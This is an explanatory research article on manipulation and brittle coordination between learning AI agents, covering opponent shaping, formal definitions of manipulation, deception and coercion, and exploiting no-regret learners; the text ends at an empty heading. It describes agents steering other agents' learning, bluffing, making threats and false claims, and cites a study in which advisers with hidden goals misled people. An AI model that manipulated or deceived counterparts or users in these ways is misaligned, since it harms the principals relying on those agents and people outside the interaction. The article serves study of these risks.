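# Manipulation and brittle coordination between AI agents: definitions and measurement

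## What are the two harms, and how do learning agents affect one another?

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that share an environment and adapt to it and to each other. An agent here is a system that observes, chooses actions and pursues an objective that its makers gave it through training or a prompt. Two harms can arise between agents even if each does well on its own. One agent may steer another to its own advantage (manipulation), or agents that work well together in training may fail when they meet new partners or conditions (brittle coordination).

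### Two cases

Suppose two trading firms deal in the same good through agents. The selling firm can supply it at 80, the buying firm can resell it at 120, and their agents usually settle at 100, so each firm gains 20 per sale. The buyer's agent learns from results, repeating profitable bids more often and bids that earn nothing less often. The seller's agent then starts to refuse every bid below 115. For a while no sales take place, and each firm forgoes the 20 it would have gained on each one. But only bids of 115 or more can still earn the buyer's agent anything, so it drifts to 115, where its firm gains 5 per sale and the seller gains 35. The seller now gains 15 more per sale than before, so four later sales make up for three lost ones. Nobody told the buyer's agent anything false. Whether the seller's tactic is manipulation or only hard bargaining depends on how manipulation is defined,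 and writers disagree about that.

*Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum, gives a simple example of the same mechanism. Two friends choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. Each prefers a different one, but both would rather go together than apart. If one player always picks Stravinsky, a learning partner is never rewarded for picking Bach and learns to pick Stravinsky.

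In the other case, neither agent gains. A company trains two vehicle agents together on narrow roads, and each learns to pull to its own left when they meet head-on. Pulling right would have worked equally well if both did it. One of them then meets an oncoming vehicle from another company, whose agent learned to pull right. One vehicle's left is the other's right, so they block the same side of the road. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) built a version of this case with language models. They fine-tuned one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left.

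The firms and the vehicle owners are principals, the people or organisations an agent acts for. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed, such as "refuse bids below 115". Reward is the number an agent is trained to increase, such as profit per sale or a point for each safe passing, and it is only a proxy for what the principal wants.

A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if no agent could raise its own expected reward by changing only its own policy. "Everyone pulls left" and "everyone pulls right" are both equilibria. Trading at 100 and trading at 115 can both be equilibria too. At either price, if the seller refuses anything lower, the buyer does best to bid exactly that price, and if the buyer never bids higher, the seller gains nothing by holding out. So the seller's agent moved the pair from one equilibrium to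 another that was better for it. The vehicles faced a distribution shift, which means that the partners, tasks or conditions in use differed from those in training.

### Three kinds of learning

The word "learns" covers three processes in this field, and the two harms do not depend on the same ones. We can write an agent's policy as $\pi(a \mid x; \phi)$, following *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). Here $a$ is the action, $x$ is the history of the agent's past observations, actions and rewards, and $\phi$ is the set of weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts.

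In ordinary training, the developer runs the agent through many episodes, adjusts $\phi$ after each batch, and then freezes it for release. The Cooperative AI Foundation calls the result a static agent. Other agents keep updating $\phi$ while in use, which the field calls online learning. The distinction is not always sharp. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) gives the example of a car fleet whose operator uses its data to train and release new policies from time to time. Each car is static during a drive, but the fleet adapts to other traffic over a year.

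The third kind changes $x$ and leaves $\phi$ fixed. A language model that has the last ten offers in its context may answer the eleventh differently, although its weights haven't changed. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) also includes in this group language agents that store reflections, extracted lessons or reusable workflows in an external memory. Strictly speaking, the policy stays the same and only its input grows. For whoever is bargaining with the model, this is hardly different from a change in the policy, except that the adaptation disappears if someone clears the context and the memory.

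Brittle coordination can arise even when agents learn only during training. If the vehicles in the example could not adapt after training, the failure would be worse, because neither could notice the mismatch and switch. One candidate remedy is adaptation in context. *CooT* (2025) describes agents that use their recent history with an unfamiliar partner to adjust to it without updating their weights. However, two cars meeting for the first time at speed have very little history to use.

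Manipulation by teaching requires a target that adapts while the other agent acts on it. The target can adapt through online updates or in context; Weis and colleagues treat in-context adaptation as a working substitute for the weight updates that earlier studies assumed. Periodic retraining may also be enough if the manipulator can wait for the next release. The teaching agent does not need to learn during use. It can follow a fixed rule that a programmer could have written by hand, such as "Refuse bids below 115".

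A fully static target cannot be taught but can still be deceived. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes traders who post orders they plan to cancel immediately, to lure others into buying or selling. A fixed policy responds to this false evidence just as it would to true evidence.

### The games that researchers use

Most of the work on steering another agent's learning uses small games that two players repeat many times, and the usual one is the prisoner's dilemma. In each round both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster and colleagues use these rewards, with the row player's first:

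| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does (0 rather than −1 if the other cooperates, −2 rather than −3 if the other defects). In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues add 2 to every payoff, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

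When a game is repeated, a player can make its behaviour depend on past rounds. A policy that remembers only the previous round consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The best-known policy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each earn −1 per round, while two players that always defect each earn −2.

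Both pairs can be equilibria. Each reward counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the same reward one round earlier, where $\gamma$ is below 1. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns a weighted average of −1 per round. Constant defection earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for an average of $-2\gamma$. Alternating between defection and cooperation averages $-3\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. Neither average exceeds −1 when $\gamma$ is at least one half, and Foerster and colleagues set it at 0.96. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, some much better for one player than for the other. Which one a pair reaches depends on how each agent learns, so an agent can gain by influencing the other's learning.

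Research on coordination mostly uses games in which all the agents receive the same reward but each has its own private observations. Games with identical rewards are called fully cooperative, and these are a special case of the partially observable stochastic game. In the general game, the environment has a state that the agents may not fully see. Each agent gets its own observation of that state, all the agents act at once, and their joint action determines the rewards and the next state.

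Two agents are driving toward a blind, narrow bend from opposite ends. Each sees only its own stretch of road, and both earn a point if both get through. A flash of the headlights could mean "I am coming" or "you go first", and it helps only if both agents attach the same meaning to it. Neither has any reason to mislead the other. Games like this are useful for research because a poor score cannot come from a clash of interests.

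Both settings lack a protection that two-player zero-sum games provide. Hammond and colleagues point out that in those games, an agent that keeps to an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a certain payoff even if its opponent departs from equilibrium, so a developer can train a strong agent without knowing whom it will face. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most a player can guarantee itself is −2, by always defecting. At the blind bend, a player may be unable to guarantee itself any worthwhile payoff.

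### Why one agent's learning changes another's problem

When an agent learns alone, the same action in the same state leads, on average, to the same result. When other agents are present, the result also depends on their policies, which change as they learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity or, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes, the moving target problem.

A change in one agent's policy can affect another agent mildly or severely. In a prisoner's dilemma where the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $2p-3$ on average and defecting earns $2p-2$. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the average payoff of either choice rises by two points. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes this effect, in which an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and surroundings stay the same. However, defecting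 is still the best action in a single round.

On the narrow road, the best action changes. If the oncoming vehicle pulls left with probability $q$, then pulling left succeeds with probability $q$ and pulling right with probability $1-q$. When $q$ falls below one half, pulling right becomes the better action, even though the road and the agent's view of it are the same. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) discusses this form of change and adds that the effect grows the less the agents know about each other's policies. Two learners may never settle on fixed policies. In the rock-paper-scissors example of *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), one agent comes to favour paper, the other learns to answer with scissors, the first adjusts to that, and the cycle continues. The standard guarantees that a learning method will reach a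 good policy assume a fixed environment, so they do not apply here.

Many methods ignore the problem. A naive learner improves its own reward as if the other agents were a fixed part of the scenery. If $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the adjustable numbers in the two agents' policies and $V^1$ is agent 1's expected return, Foerster and colleagues write the naive learner's step as

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

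which means: move a small distance $\delta$ in the direction that would raise the return most if $\theta^2$ stood still. But $\theta^2$ is moving as well. If agent 2 is also a naive learner, its step follows the slope of $V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, and that slope depends on $\theta^1$. So agent 1's behaviour partly decides what agent 2 learns next, whether or not agent 1 takes this into account. Opponent shaping is the practice of taking it into account, to help the other agent or to exploit it. The seller's agent in the trading case did so when it gave up sales in order to change the bids.

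Brittle coordination comes from the same dependence. Agents trained together keep adjusting to each other until their policies settle, and each ends up with a good response to its partner's final policy. Meeting an unfamiliar partner that behaves differently is then like a sudden jump in $q$ after learning has ended. Hammond and colleagues list the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of distribution shift.

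### Where the harms fall in the 2025 classification

Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation is desired. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared objective. Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different objectives, which they define broadly as any outcome where some agent could do better without making another worse off. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, such as sellers working together to keep prices high.

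Brittle coordination is mostly miscoordination. The paper predicts that this problem will shrink as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, except in split-second decisions and in settings where communication takes too many resources, both of which are common in road traffic.

Manipulation has no single place in the scheme. In the trading case, the sales lost during the teaching phase count as conflict, since both firms would have been better off trading. The lasting result does not count as conflict, because once the agents trade at 115, no other price would help the buyer without hurting the seller. An uneven split that wastes nothing is not a failure of any of the three kinds unless it comes about through collusion. Manipulation appears instead among the seven risk factors, the mechanisms that can lead to failure whatever the agents' objectives are. These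 factors overlap, and the list may be incomplete.

| Risk factor | What it covers | Bearing on the two harms |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know what others do not | Room for deception; partners unable to share what they see in time |
| Network effects | Small changes in links or members alter the whole group | False information passes from agent to agent |
| Selection pressures | Training and market choice favour some behaviours | Competition may reward manipulative skill |
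| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops | Partners' adaptation causes distribution shift |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make, or misuse, binding promises | Threats and extortion |
| Emergent agency | Abilities or goals appear only in the group | Groups may deceive better than single agents |
| Multi-agent security | New openings for attack | Hostile agents exploit weak ones |

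The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the classification in February 2025, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Manheim's earlier scheme separated coordination failure from adversarial exploitation. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that can do well in some circumstances acts against its own interest because of what other agents do. The definition does not require malice, so it covers the blocked vehicles as well as the overcharged buyer, but it leaves out anyone who is not a party to the interaction.

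The harm can fall on different parties. In the trading case, it falls first on the target's principal, who pays 15 more per sale. The manipulator's principal may also suffer if it never wanted the tactic and has to answer for it. Hammond and colleagues describe the law on accountability for agents' actions as underdeveloped. A group can also lose as a whole, as both firms did while no sales took place and as both vehicles do on the blocked road. If one company owns all the agents, it bears the group's entire loss.

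The people harmed most may be those with no agent in the game, such as the patient in an ambulance behind the two vehicles or the customers who pay more because sellers' agents have learned to keep prices high. In the pricing example, the agents' rewards rise while customers are harmed, so the outcome would look like a success in an experiment that recorded only rewards.

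## When does one agent's influence on another count as manipulation?

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation even for humans, so whether the seller's agent in the trading case manipulated the buyer's agent depends on the definition used. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), writing about human targets, sorted existing definitions by four conditions: the manipulator has an incentive to change the target, it intends the change, its influence is covert, and it does harm. They found a difficulty with each condition, so they offer a range of possible definitions rather than one.

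### Incentive

An AI system has an incentive to change its target if the change would raise the system's training reward. Carroll and colleagues test for this incentive with causal influence diagrams. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used these diagrams to work out what an agent would benefit from controlling. Each diagram has a decision node for the agent's choice, a utility node for the training reward, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects.

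In the trading case, the decision $D$ is the seller's rule for the whole run of trades, $X$ is the buyer's later bids, and $U$ is the seller's total profit. An arrow runs from $D$ to $X$ because refusals teach the buyer to bid more, and another from $X$ to $U$ because higher bids raise profit. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when it has such a path from the decision through $X$ to the utility. "Instrumental" means the agent gains from controlling $X$ only as a means to reward.

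The path shows that such an incentive is possible. Whether one exists depends on the numbers. The definition requires that for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

$\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before it decides. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under a decision $d$, with the agent's own choice otherwise unchanged. Suppose the seller has two possible rules, "accept 100" and "refuse anything below 115", and refusing earns more over the whole run. If the seller kept refusing but the buyer bid as it would have under "accept 100", the buyer would keep bidding 100, the seller would refuse every bid, and profit would be zero instead of 35 per sale. The two sides of the formula differ, so the seller has an incentive to control the bids.

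Carroll and colleagues object that an incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may fail to act on the incentive because it had too little data or training. A system with random weights could manipulate someone by chance, although this is extremely unlikely. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits from the text it learns to imitate, and someone who inspected only its objective would miss them. Carroll and colleagues still consider incentives important because they expect incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and because developers can change those incentives.

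Another difficulty is that helpful influence follows the same kind of path. For example, a teacher whose reward depends on the pupil's test results has an instrumental control incentive on the pupil's beliefs.

### Intent

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They state that this is not a claim about the system's mind or moral status. The condition is meant to distinguish systematic patterns from accidents.

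Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, gave a causal test for intention. They describe an agent by a utility function and a probability distribution over causal models of the world. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have performed the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. Carroll and colleagues summarise the test more loosely, saying that the agent performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to be better. That wording makes every optimal action intentional and does not separate the outcomes the agent aimed for from side effects.

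Side effects are the main concern of Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were doomed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. Leaving out some detail about random circumstances, the test is

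$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}].$$

The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy $\pi$. The right side is what it would expect from an alternative $\hat\pi$ if the outcomes $Y$ stayed as they are under $\pi$. If the alternative would then be at least as good as $\pi$, and no smaller set of outcomes would make this true, the agent chose $\pi$ to bring about $Y$.

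The seller passes this test. If bids were going to rise to 115 anyway, it would have done better to accept 100 from the start, because it would have made the early sales and still earned the same 35 per sale later. So it refused low bids in order to raise later ones. It did not intend the buying firm's loss, because its reward does not depend on how much that firm earns. An agent can therefore intend the influence without intending the harm, and a definition of manipulation has to specify which of the two it requires.

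Ward and colleagues also found that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring something about can count an agent as intending things it cannot affect. For example, a recommender might earn reward for watch time and have a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. No outcome would be better for the recommender, so under this definition it intends the user to watch in exactly those cases, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under the revised definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

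All of this assumes a utility function and a model of the world, which nobody can read directly off a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which the experimenter brings about the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They applied it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of one agent, it kept running to the right, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running that way. The behavioural and utility-based versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

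Real systems do not quite meet that standard. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence also told GPT-4 what the text was about.

Carroll and colleagues see problems both with definitions of manipulation that require intent and with those that don't. Requiring intent means having to measure it, and there is no agreement on how to do this or on how much intent is enough. Without that requirement, a system that tries a covert and harmful action once during random exploration counts as a manipulator.

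### Covertness

Covertness is the degree to which the target is unaware of how the system is trying to change the target's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If the target knows about the influence, it is persuasion when the target agrees to it and coercion otherwise.

Asking people what they noticed may not measure covertness reliably, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. People can also be content with an adviser that is working against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand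 the system instead, since covert action is harder against someone who knows how the system works.

They object that nobody has said which kind of ignorance makes a system's behavior covert. A person may not know how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it exists. If any one of these is enough, most AI systems in use today already act covertly.

### Harm

On the counterfactual account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. Deciding what would have happened otherwise is difficult. One option is to compare people with their earlier state, but people change without being manipulated, and a news reader whose beliefs have become more accurate is not worse off. Another is to estimate how they would have changed without the system. For a recommender, the comparison could be with random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's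 product or no platform at all.

In the trading case, whether the buying firm is worse off depends on the choice of comparison. It loses 15 per sale compared with buying from a seller that accepts 100, but gains 5 compared with having no supplier. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) makes this choice explicit by adding a default utility to the causal model as a standard for judging the actual outcome. The buyer does worse than a default of 20 per sale and better than a default of 0, and the mathematics does not determine which default is right.

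Carroll and colleagues object to making harm a requirement for manipulation because, outside simple settings, people will disagree about which changes are harmful, and a formal baseline may only hide the disagreement. Some researchers have responded by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. But that definition includes a program that picks maths exercises to help pupils learn, which would be useless if it did not try to influence them.

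### Definitions without intent or without a bad outcome

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, call a language agent's communication manipulative if a human responds to it in a way that benefits the agent because the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, gave them a faulty mental state, or put them under pressure, since the agent would make them worse off if they did not comply. This definition requires neither intent nor harm.

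Kenton and colleagues' definition uses benefit to the agent where other definitions use intent. Developers usually have the objective function and can check whether the response served it. If a false statement brings the agent no benefit, Kenton and colleagues treat it as an error. They admit that their definition is broad, since it covers graphic pictures of the effects of smoking and may cover a sad story or a joke with a misleading set-up. They accept this because, for safety purposes, they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it is harmless.

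If we extend the definition to AI targets and count refusing to sell as imposing a cost, the definition covers the seller's agent. It then counts nearly all hard bargaining as manipulation and no longer makes the distinction needed in the trading case.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately undermines honesty, transparency and the target's autonomy. Manipulation always does process harm, because it interferes with the target's ability to reason and decide, but it does outcome harm only if it changes a belief or an action to the target's disadvantage. The paper measures process harm by how often a model tries manipulative techniques (propensity) and outcome harm by how often people then change their minds or actions (efficacy).

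A failed attempt therefore still counts as manipulation. By contrast, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Testing before release is a reason to look at the process as well, since a developer can observe the model's behavior at that stage but not yet its effects on users.

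### Deception in a signalling game

Deception has a sharper formal definition than manipulation. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply a definition that Ward had developed with other colleagues. It uses structural causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with more than one agent. A signaller $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition if three things hold:

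1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision.
2. $T$ believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. $S$ does not believe the proposition.

In the behavioural sense used here, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

In their example, $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only $S$ knows which. It either defends or retreats. $T$ sees this and decides whether to attack, earning 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. $S$ earns 2 if $T$ does not attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak signaller therefore faces these payoffs:

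| Weak signaller's choice | $T$ attacks | $T$ does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Retreat** | 1 | 3 |
| **Defend** | 0 | 2 |

Suppose $T$ attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, as a strong one does. $T$ cannot tell weak defenders from strong ones, but nine in ten are strong, so $T$ does best to attack none of them. Neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, so this is an equilibrium.

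All three conditions hold in a round where $S$ is weak. First, $T$ does not attack. It would have done the same if it had seen that $S$ was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that $S$ was weak, so it falsely believes that $S$ is strong. Second, $S$ intends to prevent the attack by defending, because a weak signaller would rather retreat and earn 3 if $T$ were never going to attack. Third, $S$ does not believe that it is strong, because it would have defended whichever type it had observed.

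The signaller gains little by deceiving. It averages 2.9, while an honest signaller that retreats when weak would average 2.8 against the same target. $T$ averages 0.9 instead of 1.

At this equilibrium, though, $T$ may know that weak signallers always pretend, and its estimate that a defender is strong with probability 0.9 is correct. It has a "false belief" only in the sense that it acts on the likelier possibility and is sometimes wrong. The definition therefore covers a target that knows the other side's policy and still cannot do better, as well as one that has been misled about that policy. Carroll and colleagues would distinguish these cases, because only the misled target is unaware of how the influence works.

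Kenton and colleagues also define deception without referring to beliefs or intentions. Under their definition, a signaller deceives a receiver if the receiver's response benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant something false. Withholding a signal or telling a white lie can count as deception.

### Persuasion, coercion and teaching

Carroll et al. and Akbulut et al. both treat deception as one kind of manipulation, but true statements can also be used to manipulate. In an example from Carroll et al., someone who wants to keep you off a flight tells you about recent plane crashes that really happened.

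The definitions differ most on threats. Carroll and colleagues treat coercion as separate from manipulation because it leaves the victim's ability to decide intact. The coercer removes every acceptable option but one, and the victim rationally takes it. Akbulut and colleagues also separate the two, while Kenton and colleagues count pressure as one of three routes to manipulation. Experiments give some reason to keep threats separate from lies. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested frontier language models in six multi-agent environments and found two clusters of behaviour. In commissive tasks, where an agent influences others through a commitment such as a promise or a threat, the wording of the prompt could matter most. In assertive tasks, where it does so through a claim about the facts, the difficulty of the task mattered most. A single manipulation score for a model would combine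 these two kinds of behaviour.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions written for AI targets and classifies influence by how it reaches the target's decision. Persuasion uses information, arguments or framings to lead the target to prefer the requested action. Deception gives the target false information. Coercion threatens and imposes penalties. An AI agent may not experience harm, but it depends on tools, task completion and performance scores, which another agent can put at risk.

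Teaching, which here means changing what another agent learns from the results of its actions, is hard to classify in this scheme. By the end of the trading case, the buyer's agent prefers to bid 115, which resembles persuasion. But it developed that preference because the seller made every lower bid fail, which resembles coercion. A patient tutor and an exploitative trader can use the same method, so the method alone does not determine whether teaching is manipulative. That depends more on what the learner ends up with and whether the learner or its principal could have objected.

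### When the target is an AI agent

Most of these definitions rely on rational deliberation or autonomy, and a bidding program has neither in the ordinary sense. The nearest equivalent is the procedure an agent is supposed to use to turn evidence into actions. A jailbreak, which is text written to make a language model ignore its restrictions, bypasses this procedure. The seller's refusals do not appear to bypass it, because they are accurate evidence about which bids succeed, and the buyer's agent learns from them as its developers intended.

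But one could also call the procedure flawed, because the buyer's agent, as a naive learner, cannot consider that the refusals might stop if it held out. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition of manipulation by Susser and colleagues that includes exploiting someone's "decision-making vulnerabilities", and this inability looks like one. Whether the seller bypassed the buyer's reasoning then depends on whether we treat naive learning as the agent's normal way of reasoning or as a defect in it.

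Covertness is even harder to apply to AI agents, because nobody can ask a bidding program what it noticed. A substitute based on the behavioural definition of belief is to check whether the target would act differently if it had observed the other agent's plan. A naive learner has no input for such information, so it would act the same either way and the test would be uninformative. An experimenter could instead build a version of the buyer's agent that takes the seller's plan into account. If that version holds out for 100, the original agent's ignorance made a difference. If it also bids 115, the seller had the stronger position.

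The other possibility is to judge covertness by what the principal could see. Covertness matters because people cannot refuse or resist influence they don't know about, and in the trading case the buying firm is the one that could step in and switch the agent off. On this view, the influence is covert if the firm could not have recognised the tactic from its records, which an auditor can check.

Harm, too, makes more sense for the principal than for the agent, because the agent's reward can conflict with the principal's interests. If the buying firm had rewarded its agent for each completed purchase regardless of price, the agent would lose nothing by buying at 115, but the firm would still overpay. With process harm, it is unclear whether distorting a program's decisions wrongs anyone. If it does, the victim is most likely the principal, who relied on the program to decide on its behalf.

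### Four test cases

Applying the definitions to particular cases shows where they disagree.

- **Bluff:** a poker agent raises on a weak hand, and an opponent with a better hand folds.
- **Threat:** a buyer's agent tells a supplier's agent that it will cut off its access to a shared tool unless it lowers its price. The threat is real, and the supplier's agent gives in.
- **Shaped learner:** two agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are stuck in mutual defection, at −2 per round. One switches to tit-for-tat so that the other, a naive learner, will learn to cooperate. Both end up earning −1.
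- **False claim:** a seller's agent states that a battery lasts ten hours when its own data say six, and the buyer's agent chooses it over a better product.

The influencing agent gains and passes the test of intent in every case. For instance, if the learner were going to cooperate anyway, the influencing agent could defect and earn 0 instead of −1.

| Definition | Bluff | Threat | Shaped learner | False claim |
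|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive and intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | The hand is hidden, the practice is not | No | Unclear for a naive learner | Yes |
| Harm against a counterfactual | Yes, it loses the pot | Yes | No, if the alternative is mutual defection | Yes |
| All four conditions of Carroll and colleagues | Arguable | No (coercion) | No | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, extended to AI targets | Yes, through a faulty belief | Yes, through pressure | Yes, if punishing defection is pressure | Yes |
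| Akbulut and colleagues, extended to AI targets | Process harm arguable, outcome harm | No (coercion) | Neither harm is evident | Both harms |
| Deception in a causal game | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Smith and colleagues | Deception | Coercion | Between persuasion and coercion | Deception |

Only the false claim counts as manipulation or deception under every definition. Researchers who want results that don't depend on the choice of definition should therefore start with false statements about facts the influencing agent knows.

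Whether the shaped learner is harmed depends on the baseline. It gains 1 per round compared with mutual defection, but loses 1 compared with exploiting a partner that always cooperates, which would have given it a payoff of 0 per round. Few people would call the loss of that opportunity a harm, but it can count as one under the counterfactual formula. Game theorists also use "manipulable" in a sense that avoids this question. They call a learning algorithm manipulable if a planning opponent can earn more against it than a benchmark set by the game.

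Whether the bluff counts as manipulation is arguable because poker players consent in advance to others misrepresenting their hands, but not to being fooled in any particular round. Principals can make similar agreements for their agents. The rules of a trading platform might allow agents to conceal the lowest price they would accept but forbid them to lie about the goods. A trader who loses money because of a concealed price would then have much less to complain about than one who bought the six-hour battery.

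## When can an agent that plans ahead exploit a learning algorithm?

Game theorists define manipulability for learning algorithms without reference to intent or covertness, and they have proved theorems about it. Two players repeat a game for $T$ rounds. One, the learner, picks its actions with a learning algorithm. The other, the optimizer, knows how that algorithm works and plans against it. The algorithm is manipulable if, in some game, an optimizer can beat its own Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round, however many rounds they play.

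### The Stackelberg value

The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer can earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy, to which the learner responds optimally. The strategy may be random, such as "refuse half of all low bids". As a formula,

$$V=\max_{\alpha}\;\max_{b\,\in\,\mathrm{BR}(\alpha)} u_O(\alpha,b).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the optimizer's strategy, $\mathrm{BR}(\alpha)$ is the set of actions that earn the learner the most against $\alpha$, and $u_O$ is the optimizer's average payoff. If several of the learner's actions tie, the formula uses the one that gives the optimizer the highest payoff.

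The trading case, cut down to two rules and two bids, has these gains per round, with the seller's first:

| | Buyer bids 100 | Buyer bids 115 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept 100 or more** | 20, 20 | 35, 5 |
| **Refuse anything below 115** | 0, 0 | 35, 5 |

Committing to the second rule earns the seller 35, the most it can earn from any outcome, so its Stackelberg value is $V=35$. The seller's agent ended up earning this much per sale, and slightly less on average because of the sales it gave up. By this definition, it did not manipulate the buyer's agent, although it took most of the buyer's gain.

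Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to $V$ against any learner that meets a basic standard of competence. The optimizer plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is the learner's only best response, and waits for the learner to find it. Earning $V$ therefore shows only that the learner learns, which is why exploitation requires earning more than $V$. To do that, the optimizer has to change its behaviour over time in a way that takes advantage of how the algorithm learns.

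### Regret and swap regret

The basic standard of competence is low regret. Let $r_{i,t}$ be what action $i$ would have earned in round $t$, and let $i_t$ be the action the learner played. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}=\max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_{i,t}-r_{i_t,t}\right).$$

Regret is the gap between the learner's total payoff and the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps expected regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, written $o(T)$, on every possible sequence of payoffs, so expected regret per round shrinks towards zero.

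*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a common no-regret algorithm called exponential weights, or multiplicative weights. The learner keeps a running total $U_a$ of what each action $a$ would have earned so far, and plays $a$ with probability proportional to $(1+\epsilon)^{U_a/h}$, where payoffs lie between 0 and $h$ and $\epsilon$ sets the speed of learning. With a suitable $\epsilon$, $k$ actions and $T$ rounds, expected regret per round is at most $2h\sqrt{\ln k/T}$. For three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.02. The learner has to randomize because an opponent that can predict its next action with certainty can make that action worthless every time.

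Swap regret is a stricter measure:

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_{\pi(i_t),t}-r_{i_t,t}\right),$$

where $\pi$ assigns each action a substitute. A learner that played two actions might have done better by replacing only one of them, and swap regret counts that missed gain. Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every action with the same substitute, so it can never exceed swap regret.

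### How an optimizer beats a common learner

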